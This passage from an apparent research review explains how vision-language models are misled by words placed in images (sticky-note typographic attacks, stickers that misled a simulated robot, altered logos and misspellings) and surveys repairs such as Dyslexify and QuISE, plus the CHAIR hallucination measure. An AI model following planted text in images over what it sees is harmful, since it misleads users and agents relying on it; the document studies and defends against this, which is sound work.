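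The unfiltered models may do better partly because they are worse at reading text, since a note can't mislead a model that can't read it. The blank-note test is too easy to show what else these models failed to learn.

The problem does not get worse with every generation. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 scored 39.7% with the handwritten word, while the version trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%, even though OpenAI's CLIP was used to help select that data. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP responds more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP to single words on plain backgrounds. Yet OpenCLIP is less likely to choose the word when the picture also contains an object.

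### Two options instead of a caption

SCAM's main limitation is that models chose between two answers, one of which was always the misleading word, instead of writing captions. A captioning model could write "a clock beside a note that says taxi", which would be correct but was not an option. It could also write "a taxi" if its instructions didn't mention a clock. GPT-4o's 3.2% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often it would copy the word into a caption.

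An experiment in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) comes closer to free description because it gave the models no answer options. Two models gave short answers to questions about 1,810 images with misleading text. SCAM supplied 1,010 of the images, and the rest came from SceneTAP, a set in which software chose misleading text to suit each scene. Replacing the misleading text with an irrelevant word raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 points for LLaVA-OneVision, bringing it close to the level for images without added text. Misleading words therefore cause errors even when the question doesn't suggest them as answers. The error may be less common in captions, though, because a caption can mention both the clock and the note, while a short answer usually has room for only one.

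Newer models do better on the original SCAM photographs, but text can still mislead them. GPT-4.1 mini chose the right option for 99.1% of the handwritten notes in Lu and colleagues' tests. It got only 54.8% right on another set, in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text for each picture. Some of those questions may have been hard anyway, but rewriting the text raised the score to 76.7%, so the text accounted for at least 22 points. The newest models in either study date from 2025, and the results may not hold for those released in 2026.

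### The parts of CLIP that pass on written words

Most current CLIP image encoders have a list of numbers for each patch and one extra list that serves as a summary. Layer by layer, components called attention heads gather information from the patches into the summary, and CLIP compares the final version with the text. Each head gives a weight to every patch and to the summary itself, and the weights add up to 1. A head that puts most of its weight on the patches showing the sticky note mainly copies information about the note into the summary.

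In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where the written word enters the summary. At each layer, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the summary and another to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to identify in the first half of the layers, but accuracy then rose steeply and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model.

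To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a score:

$$T_h = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\text{weight of head } h \text{ on patches with text}}{\text{weight of head } h \text{ on all patches}}$$

In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the layers, and the word became easy to identify only after the summary had passed through them.

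A high score shows where a head gets its information, but not that the head causes wrong answers. Hufe and colleagues therefore changed the weights. When they moved weight from the patches to the summary, the heads copied less from the image and the misleading word became a less likely answer. Moving weight towards the patches made it more likely.

The repair, called Dyslexify, switches such heads off by setting their contribution to the summary to zero. The procedure starts with the highest-scoring head and works down the list, keeping a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. At most 10.1% of a model's heads end up switched off, and the model needs no retraining.

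On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 real photographs with misleading words, the repair raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points across five sizes of OpenCLIP, to between 62% and 73%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects mostly changed by less than a point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points. Lu and colleagues later tested the repair on SCAM's handwritten notes, where it raised an OpenCLIP model's accuracy from 70.2% to 89.0%.

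Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau had tried to separate written from visual concepts in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022). They worked on CLIP's finished output rather than its heads. They trained a projection, a matrix that multiplies the output to remove the directions that carry spelling and keep those that describe what things look like. They also trained a second projection that does the reverse. The method works only to the extent that the two kinds of information lie in different directions. Dyslexify needs no training and acts earlier, before the word enters the summary.

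Switching off heads is not always the best repair. On 180 test photographs that the 2022 project also produced, Dyslexify raised one OpenCLIP model's accuracy from 50.6% to 60.6%, while Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to put before each label, reached 82.8%. On RTA-100, Dyslexify did better, with 71.0% against 62.2% for Defense-Prefix.

Such repairs suit systems that use CLIP's summary directly and don't need to read text. One example is a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, which lost up to 22 points of accuracy when Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to the images. Dyslexify restored up to 19.3 points. Another example is the simulated household robot in *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026). Stickers naming the object it was looking for misled the robot in 68% of 59 test runs. Iranmanesh and Liu had added CLIP to the robot because its original object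 detector does not respond to written words.

These repairs help captioning models less. LLaVA's decoder receives the lists for the patches, which Dyslexify leaves unchanged, so the written word still reaches it, a limit Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. A projection applied only to CLIP's finished summary would have the same problem. Extending either repair to the patches might stop the decoder from writing "a taxi", but it could also prevent the correct caption "a white mug with the word TAXI on it".

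### Replacing the word in the image

QuISE changes the image, not the model, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are not public. Lu and colleagues first tested which property of misleading text lowers accuracy, using 600 images and two models. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the misleading text and 88.9% on the same images without it. Changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing or changing the text's meaning, for example by scrambling the letters or substituting a neutral word, raised it to 86.6%, so the models were mainly responding to what the text meant.

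Suppose someone asks a model what is on the kitchen counter and the model answers "a taxi" because of the word TAXI on the mug. QuISE has the model pick out any text that might affect its answer, while a separate text-recognition program finds where that text is. It then makes two copies of the photograph, replacing TAXI with a different irrelevant word in each, and asks the question again for both. If both answers are "a mug", QuISE accepts that answer, but if they differ, it keeps the original one. When the question is what the mug says, the two copies should produce different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer, "TAXI", which is correct.

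The table gives the results for SCAM's handwritten notes. It also includes a simpler method from *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), which prompts the model to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Asked to look for suspicious text | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 86.9% | 98.7% |
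| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 89.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Asking the models to look for suspicious text helped three of them but made LLaVA-OneVision worse. When Westerhoff and colleagues added a plain warning to their question ("Do not get fooled by typographic attacks"), the results hardly changed.

Across all of Lu and colleagues' tests with misleading text, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the text and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. Its main drawback, which the 1% figure leaves out, appears when the user asks about the text itself. On two sets of questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only 80.5% of its usual score. The loss occurs when both altered copies lead to the same wrong answer. With only one altered copy, the model kept just 40.5%, so the check for agreement prevents most of the damage. QuISE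 also takes more computation, because the model has to select the text, judge the replacement words and answer the question up to three times.

The method would need changes before it could produce captions. Two captions of the same photograph seldom match word for word, so a program would have to compare the objects they name. Each altered copy also contains a word that was not in the scene, and an accurate captioning model would include it in the caption, so the program would have to take the objects from the altered copies and the lettering from the original photograph.

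## Misspelled signs and altered logos

Models can read a word correctly but report it in place of the object beside it, as happened with the sticky notes. They also make the reverse error, reporting the usual word or design instead of the one in the image. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs so that a MOTEL sign read MMOTEL and a PULL sign read PULLa. Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". This error does little harm with a door sign, but it could change a surname, a product code or the name of a medicine.

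The language prior could be so strong that it outweighs a letter the vision encoder recorded, or the encoder could fail to record the letter properly. Applied to both readings, the formula for the language prior shows how the two causes combine:

$$\frac{p(\text{PULL} \mid \text{image})}{p(\text{PULLa} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{p(\text{PULL})}{p(\text{PULLa})} \times \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{PULL})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{PULLa})}$$

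Suppose PULL is a thousand times as probable as PULLa before the model receives the image. If the extra letter makes the image fit PULLa a hundred times better than PULL, PULL is still ten times as probable. If the encoder loses the letter, the image fits both spellings about equally well, and PULL remains about a thousand times as probable. To separate the causes, an experiment has to change either the prior ratio or the ratio of fits and leave the other roughly as it was.

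### TextHalu-Bench

Liu and colleagues collected 1,730 examples from seven public sets of images, choosing text that the prior does not help with, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some questions ask the model to write down all the text in the image. Others are multiple-choice, with wrong options that include look-alike characters and words from elsewhere in the same picture. The score is the average F1 over the two kinds of question:

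$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the transcription questions, $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the image, and $R$ is the share of the image's words that the model wrote. People scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

The low scores do not show that the prior caused the errors, because Liu and colleagues also favoured images with low contrast, unusual fonts and partly hidden text, which make any word hard to read. Reading MMOTEL as "MOTEL" counts the same as any other misreading, and the set has no matching images with ordinary words for comparison.

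To look for a cause, they compared the layers of the decoder. For each wrong answer, they took the first wrong token and the token that should have been there, and estimated how probable each was at layer $\ell$:

$$S_\ell = \frac{P_\ell(\text{wrong})}{P_\ell(\text{wrong}) + P_\ell(\text{right})}$$

They also measured the share of attention among image patches that went to patches with text. Layers that gave the text more attention tended to favour the wrong token less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention to the text prevents the error, but layers differ in many other ways, so the correlations do not show that attention is the cause.

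Their repair needs no retraining and has two steps. ZoomText estimates where the text is. It selects the 128 patches that get the most attention from the words of the question, then drops those whose attention pattern hardly changes between the first and last layers, on the assumption that they are background. Grounded Layer Correction then finds the layer $\ell^*$ that gives the remaining patches the most attention and mixes a little of its output into that of the last layer $L$:

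$$\hat{H} = 0.9\,H_L + 0.1\,H_{\ell^*}$$

| Model | TextHalu-Bench | With the repair | TextVQA | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 27.9 | 28.5 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Mini-Monkey | 46.5 | 50.6 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.3 | 53.8 | 79.1 | 80.3 |

The repair did not harm the reading of ordinary text, which makes up most of TextVQA, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap between Qwen2.5-VL and people, and answers took about a third longer. Fine-tuning Mini-Monkey on some 10,000 images with edited text raised its score by 1.0 point, and asking it to check its answer against the image raised it by 0.3. Mixing in a randomly chosen middle layer also reduced errors on TextHalu-Bench but made the reading of ordinary text somewhat less accurate, so the benefit does not depend entirely on finding the layer that attends most to text.

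### Automatic spelling correction

A cleaner test uses legible but misspelled text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean web text after changing about 5% of the characters. They scrambled letters ("sdanartd" for "standard"), swapped in look-alikes ("stsndord") or substituted random letters ("xkpmewqi"). Fifteen systems then transcribed the pages.

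On the English pages with scrambled words, Gemini-3-Flash and two traditional text-recognition programs never restored the original spelling. Restorations made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled words and 59% of those made by olmOCR, a vision-language model built for reading documents. Lee and colleagues describe such figures as shares of all the altered words, but this cannot be correct given their own error rates. GPT-5.4-mini got only 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 0.8% of them. The highest restoration rate was about 4.8%, for InternVL3.5.

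Models' tendency to correct misspelled words also explains little of the overall increase in errors. When some words on a page were scrambled, Qwen3-VL's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. Those words had no misspellings to correct, and the cause of the extra errors is unclear.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL to read it.

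| Highlighted word | Copied exactly | Changed back to the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelled | 96.4% | – |
| Letters scrambled | 69.2% | 4.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 62.8% | 6.0% |
| Random letters | 76.2% | 0.0% |

Random strings are even less probable as text than scrambled words, yet the model copied them more often. This fits the formula, where the prior can shift a reading towards a real word only if the image fits that word fairly well, and no real word looks like "xkpmewqi". The model read scrambled words of four to six letters as the original word in 8% to 10% of cases, but never did so with words of eight letters or more.

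Lee and colleagues reject attention as the explanation. The model gave altered words more attention than correct ones in several layers, and it corrected a word when its internal state stayed close to the state for the correct spelling. Of the 20 scrambled words it corrected, 19 were in the quarter with the most similar states. But this comparison is nearly circular. It uses the last layer, from which the model computes its answer, so two runs that are about to produce the same word will have similar states there. The words in that quarter also received about a quarter less attention than those whose states had changed most, as Liu and colleagues would predict. But short words cover fewer patches, and that alone might explain the difference.

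*LinguDistill* (2026) offers more direct evidence for the prior, because it compares a small vision-language model with a version trained to have stronger language skills. On 50 images of non-words, the version with stronger language skills made 11 errors, such as reading PEAEC as "peace", while the original model made 4. The difference is in the expected direction, but 50 images are too few to settle the matter.

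Even a single model can correct misspellings inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a Qwen 3.6 model transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees) but kept "permamentes" (for *permanentes*). A historian could not tell from such a transcript which spellings were in the original. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic print. All five vision-language models they tested transcribed the altered text less faithfully than two traditional programs did.

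An explicit instruction helps somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors caused by scrambling fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but errors on unaltered pages rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Traditional programs avoid correction, but they have trouble with decorative lettering. For *TYPESCORE*, Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people transcribe the text in 590 computer-generated images. GPT-4o sometimes corrected typos, but its average edit distance from the human transcriptions was 0.32, compared with 0.65 for a traditional program (0 is a perfect match).

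### A fourth stripe

Familiar designs cause the same problem as familiar words, and much more often. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 images in seven domains, most showing something well known with one small change. For instance, a shoe has an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, and a puma has five legs. They used image generators to edit the photographs and code to draw the flags, boards and other abstract images, and people removed unclear results. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

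All five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the test images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and they gave the usual but wrong answer 75.7% of the time.

| Domain | Correct | Usual but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
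| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The optical illusions raise the average because a model can get their yes-or-no questions right half the time by guessing. Without them, average accuracy would be about 11%. The researchers invented the grid patterns, so no model could have learned them in training. The models still often gave the number that would fit the surrounding cells, so an expectation can also come from the rest of the picture.

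The images were not too difficult for people. Volunteers who viewed an animal for two seconds answered 94% of questions about altered animals correctly. But people too fall back on what is normal when they have little time to look. With only a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 50%, and about a third of the answers were the usual number of legs.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the usual answer. They are probably right, since the share of usual answers fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only about half as much. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The models also count poorly, so they still made many errors when they relied less on the usual answer.

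Printing the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" over the four-striped logo, reduced accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. All five models did worse, and o3 and o4-mini dropped the most, by over 6 points each. Unlike the words on the sticky notes, these labels were accurate, but they still misled the models, presumably by making them more likely to answer with the usual number of stripes.

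Telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge raised scores by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised scores by 2.7. For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. The decline does not prove that further reasoning caused errors, because models may reason longest about the hardest images. o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

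A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge the image answered 52% of questions correctly when it used these tools. But it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was 25%, compared with 23% for the version without tools.

The newest models Vo and colleagues tested, both from 2025, were Grok-4, which scored 17.7%, and GPT-5, which scored 30.7%. GPT-5 got 85% of the questions about chess pieces right but only 5% of those about legs. Models from 2026 may do better.

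### Five legs in the encoder, four in the answer

Vo and colleagues also tested whether information about an animal's extra leg reaches the decoder. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small LLaVA-OneVision model to tell five-legged animals from four-legged ones. For comparison, they repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where neither number is more usual.

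| Source of the answer | Animals, four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier after the connector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the decoder's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals, although information that distinguished them from four-legged ones was present through its last layer. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the encoder was not the main obstacle. However, an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifiers may have detected traces of editing instead of counting legs. The rectangles avoid that problem, and the model again failed to use information it had. But no prior favours four rectangles over five, so part of the failure must come from a decoder that is bad at counting.

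Attention to the right place did not guarantee a correct answer either. When Qwen2.5-VL counted the rings of an altered Audi logo, its last layer attended strongly to all five, yet the model answered "4". Vo and colleagues found the same mismatch with flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals. This suggests that more attention to the relevant area would not be enough.

Training to locate objects seems to help more. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, counts by listing the position of each object it finds, and it got 74% of the questions about legs right. The extra legs therefore can't have been too faint for a model to detect. Moondream scored only 17% on logos and 0% on the patterned grids.

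### Two texts in the same place

Some failures originate in how models process the image. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues built DecoyBench, a set of 300 images that each superimpose two phrases of the same length. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, such as SORRY ROBOT, and soft shading spells the other, such as HAPPY HUMAN.

Sharp detail is a change in brightness over a few pixels, and soft detail is a gradual change over many. Researchers call these high and low spatial frequencies. Shrinking an image removes the sharp detail first. If an image goes from 512 to 64 pixels on each side, every block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes one pixel, and in the simplest method its brightness is the average of the block:

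$$\text{new pixel} = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sum_{j=1}^{8} \text{pixel}_{ij}$$

Shrinking an image can average each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one new pixel. A black line one pixel wide across a white block covers 8 of its 64 pixels, so the new pixel is only one-eighth black and the line almost vanishes. A grey area 40 pixels wide fills whole blocks and stays just as dark. People can get a similar effect by squinting or stepping back.

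Ten people and six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families read the images at both sizes. The models' figures are ranges across all six models and two prompts.

| Text and image size | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Shaded text, 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Outlined text, 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded text, 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

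The language prior cannot easily explain this result, because both phrases consist of ordinary words. The models could also read the shaded text once the outlines had gone. The most likely explanation is that sharp edges dominate the visual information when both kinds of detail are present. However, İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shaded text alone at 512 pixels, so the models may just be bad at reading large, soft letters. They also could not inspect the vision encoders of these commercial models to find where the shaded text was lost. A program could work around the problem by submitting each such image at both sizes.

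One of the two prompts described the layers, explained how to read each and instructed the model to return a single text if it could read only one. The two Gemini models still returned an average of 1.99 and 1.87 texts per image, up from 1.09 and 1.02 with a plain request. The second text was almost never right. Usually it had nothing to do with the shaded phrase, though sometimes it contained a few correct letters and plausible guesses for the rest. The prompt made a second phrase probable even though the image supplied little usable evidence for it.

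The two Claude models were just as unable to read the shading, but they returned only 1.02 and 1.03 texts on average, so a model that cannot read something does not always invent a substitute.

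## Counting invented objects in captions of everyday photographs

Captioning models also invent objects in ordinary photographs that contain no misleading words or altered logos. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, made the first systematic count of these errors. They ran the leading captioning models of the day on about 5,000 photographs from COCO and found an invented object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the study's measure, CHAIR. *VIGOR* (November 2026) uses it to test a new way of generating captions.

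### How CHAIR works

CHAIR is short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The table applies both to three captions. The first describes the imaginary kitchen photograph, the second is also made up, and a model in the study wrote the third.

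| Caption | Objects mentioned | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| a cup on a counter next to a fridge and a sink | 3 | 2 (fridge, sink) |
| a puppy asleep on a couch | 2 | 0 |
| a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | 3 | 1 (bench) |

Three of the eight objects are invented, so the per-object rate is 37.5%. Two of the three captions contain an invented object, so the per-caption rate is 67%. If the first caption had left out the sink, the per-object rate would have fallen to 2/7, or 29%, but the per-caption rate would have stayed at 67%. *THRONE* (2024), which presents a rival test, criticises the per-caption rate for hiding such differences, especially in long captions. It also describes published per-object scores as averages of per-image rates, which would give 33% here instead of 37.5%.

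The program that computes CHAIR checks captions only for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. It makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so "puppy" counts as a dog and "woman" as a person. It ignores "counter", which isn't one of the 80. A rule for two-word names keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

An object counts as present if it appears either in COCO's labels, for which people outlined the objects in each photograph, or in the human captions. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, so with the labels alone, a correctly mentioned coffee table would count as invented. The human captions cover such cases, but their writers often left out things they could see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, the measured rates of invented objects went up because correct mentions counted as errors.

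### Architectures and training goals

The models differed mainly in how the decoder, a small recurrent network, received the image. They also differed in training. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of human captions. Self-critical training has the model write whole captions and makes those with high CIDEr scores more probable.

| Model | What the decoder receives | Captions with an invented object, ordinary training | Same, self-critical training | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, self-critical training |
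|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | One summary of the image, repeated at every word | 17.7% | 17.7% | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| FC | One summary, at the start only | 15.4% | 14.4% | 95.8 | 103.9 |
| Att2In | Separate areas of the image | 10.8% | 12.2% | 102.0 | 106.7 |
| TopDown | Separate areas of the image | 8.4% | 13.6% | 107.6 | 117.2 |
| TopDown-BB | Areas likely to contain objects | 8.3% | 10.4% | 113.7 | 120.6 |
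| Neural Baby Talk | Objects named by a detector | 7.4% | – | 105.1 | – |

Models that could attend to separate areas of the image invented fewer objects than models that received a single summary of it. Neural Baby Talk had the lowest rate of invented objects, but its object detector had learned from COCO's labels, which probably helped it on a test of COCO objects.

With ordinary training, models with higher CIDEr scores usually invented fewer objects, but Neural Baby Talk invented fewer than TopDown-BB despite scoring 8.6 points lower. Training directly for CIDEr weakened the link further. It raised all five models' CIDEr scores, but three of the models also invented objects more often. TopDown's score rose by 9.6 points, while the share of its captions containing an invented object rose by more than half.

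Training a model to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones had the opposite effect. One such model's CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of its captions with an invented object also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. The caption with the bench scored 87, while TopDown's correct caption for the same photograph, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 54. Apparently, a familiar phrase can raise a caption's score more than a wrong noun lowers it. Across individual captions from three models, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26. When people rated captions of 500 images, adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with their ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

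The harm from self-critical training may depend partly on the decoding rule. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. With greedy decoding, the self-critical version of Att2In invented objects in 10.8% of captions instead of 12.2%. The ordinarily trained version had the same 10.8% rate with beam search, and ordinarily trained models did worse without beam search. Self-critical training therefore seems to have done no harm to Att2In under greedy decoding. The study does not give the corresponding figure for TopDown, where the increase was largest.

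### Visual mistakes and language priors

One of the captions in the study was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", for a photograph without a fork. The model could have mistaken something in the image for a fork, or it could have added the word because forks often follow plates of food in captions. To tell such errors apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more predictors. The image-only predictor estimated the probability of each of the 80 objects from the photograph. The text-only predictor ranked possible next words from the caption so far. Each object word $w$ then received two scores:

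$$\text{image consistency} = P(w \mid \text{image}) \qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ given the earlier words}}$$

The text-only predictor ranked "fork" first, which gives a language consistency of 1. If it had ranked "fork" fourth, the score would have been 0.25. The image-only predictor's main predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the fork seems to come from the language prior.

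The researchers compared these scores across five versions of TopDown, each simpler than the last. The full version invented an object in 10.8% of captions. When a plain average of the image areas replaced attention, the rate rose to 14.2%. When the decoder received only a ready-made summary of the image, it rose to 25.7%. Errors tended to agree more with the text-only predictor in versions that invented more objects, and more with the image-only predictor in versions that invented fewer. The FC model's errors changed similarly during training, at first resembling the text-only predictor's and later the image-only predictor's.

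The experiment removed visual detail directly, so its results are good evidence that poorer visual information causes more invented objects. They do not show how much a model's design matters in general, because FC's rate was 23.6% in this experiment and 15.4% in the main comparison. Training details may matter about as much as differences between designs.

The evidence that language priors cause the errors is weaker. Nobody changed the prior while keeping the image the same, and the two predictors do not separate the causes cleanly. The image-only predictor can learn that photographs of kitchens usually contain sinks, and so may predict one that isn't there. The text-only predictor uses a caption that already contains information from the image. If the captioning model recognised the kitchen and wrote "kitchen", a high rank for "sink" partly reflects the image. One score is a probability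 and the other is based on a rank, so they can show which of two models relies more on the prior, but not how much of a model's error comes from it.

Other results fit the prior explanation. Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of invented objects, and almost every model invented dining tables most often. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before an invented table, as in "sitting on top of a table". Rohrbach and colleagues also retrained some of the models on a different split of COCO, in which pairs of objects that appeared together in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. FC's per-caption rate rose from 15.4% to 21.3% and TopDown's from 8.4% to 11.3%. After retraining, the errors agreed less with the image-only predictor but about as much with the text-only one.

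An invented object can also change the rest of the caption. When the researchers blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one differed in 47.3% of cases. Some of these changes were harmless rewording, but in other captions an invented cat had led to an invented chair.

### What CHAIR misses or miscounts

CHAIR can't detect an invented guitar, kettle or lamp, because none of these is among COCO's 80 kinds of object. It also misses errors because its synonym list treats different things as the same. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a child playing the drums. If a model writes "a man playing the guitar", CHAIR finds no invented object, since "man" and "child" both count as a person and a guitar is not one of the 80 kinds.

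CHAIR also ignores context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that describing an empty park as "a great place for people" would count as inventing people. A caption reporting that a shirt has "cat in the house" written on it would count as inventing a cat, so CHAIR can penalise a model for correctly describing text in a picture. The paper's analysis excludes the word "orange" because CHAIR counts the colour as the fruit. CHAIR also fails to count an invented second person when the photograph contains only one.

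When a photograph's labels omit an object, a caption that correctly mentions it counts as an error. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, checked apparent errors on a yes-or-no test that uses COCO photographs. In about 20% of these cases, the answer marked correct was wrong or disputable, for example because people disagree on whether a truck is a car. CHAIR also accepts objects named in the human captions, so its error rate may differ, but Amirloo and colleagues found it "significantly noisy" as well.

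Repeating real objects can improve a caption's score. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) note in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* that the per-object rate counts every mention. A caption with one real cup and one invented fridge has a rate of 50%, but if it mentions the cup three times, the rate falls to 25%. Some methods for reducing invented objects make models repeat themselves, so the models can score better without inventing fewer objects.

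### Shorter captions score better

A model that always wrote "a photograph of a room" would never invent a COCO object. Even among useful captions, longer ones have more chances to go wrong. If each object has a probability $p$ of being invented, independently of the others, a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one invented object with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, that is 27% for three objects and 47% for six, although the model is equally reliable in both cases.

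In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured the effect by having LLaVA-1.5 describe the same 400 COCO photographs with three limits on caption length.

| Token limit | Average words | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
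| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows that the extra errors did not come only from mentioning more objects. Because the model used greedy decoding, a longer caption begins with the same words as the shorter one. If objects are spread evenly through the captions, roughly 28% of the objects added between the 64-token and 128-token limits were invented, compared with 11% of those in the first 64 tokens.

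Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between caption length and invented objects. But captions in 2018 averaged about nine words, and their length varied little. Even in captions this short, invented objects tended to come late, at the sixth word on average.

Longer captions may contain more invented objects because models run out of visible things to describe, rather than because of length itself. When Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped COCO photographs to about a third of their area in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, invented objects appeared earlier in the captions, perhaps because the cropped images had less to describe. The 128-token captions would fit this explanation if LLaVA kept generating text after naming most of what it recognised.

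A remedy can lower CHAIR just by making captions shorter. Sandhu and colleagues tested one that retrained a small part of LLaVA and discouraged object words when the model's attention to the image was low. With a limit of 128 tokens, it reduced the per-caption rate from 51.3% to 21.5%, but it also reduced the average length from 84.2 words to 43.7. With a limit of 64 tokens, the unaltered model's captions averaged 49.5 words, much closer to the remedy's length, and their rate was 28.0%. Compared with those captions, the remedy's improvement is 6.5 percentage points instead of 29.8. In the main test, the remedy also lowered recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, from 78% to 70%.

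Researchers have tried several ways to account for caption length. *VIGOR* reports results for limits of 64 and 512 tokens, and Wu and colleagues also compare captions cut to equal length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts invented objects per 100 tokens, which gives about 1.1 for LLaVA-1.5. That paper treats this rate as a control for length, but the control is only partial because invented objects are more common late in a caption, so stopping early also lowers the rate. Amirloo and colleagues recommend reporting recall alongside CHAIR, which at least shows when a model has improved its score by leaving objects out.

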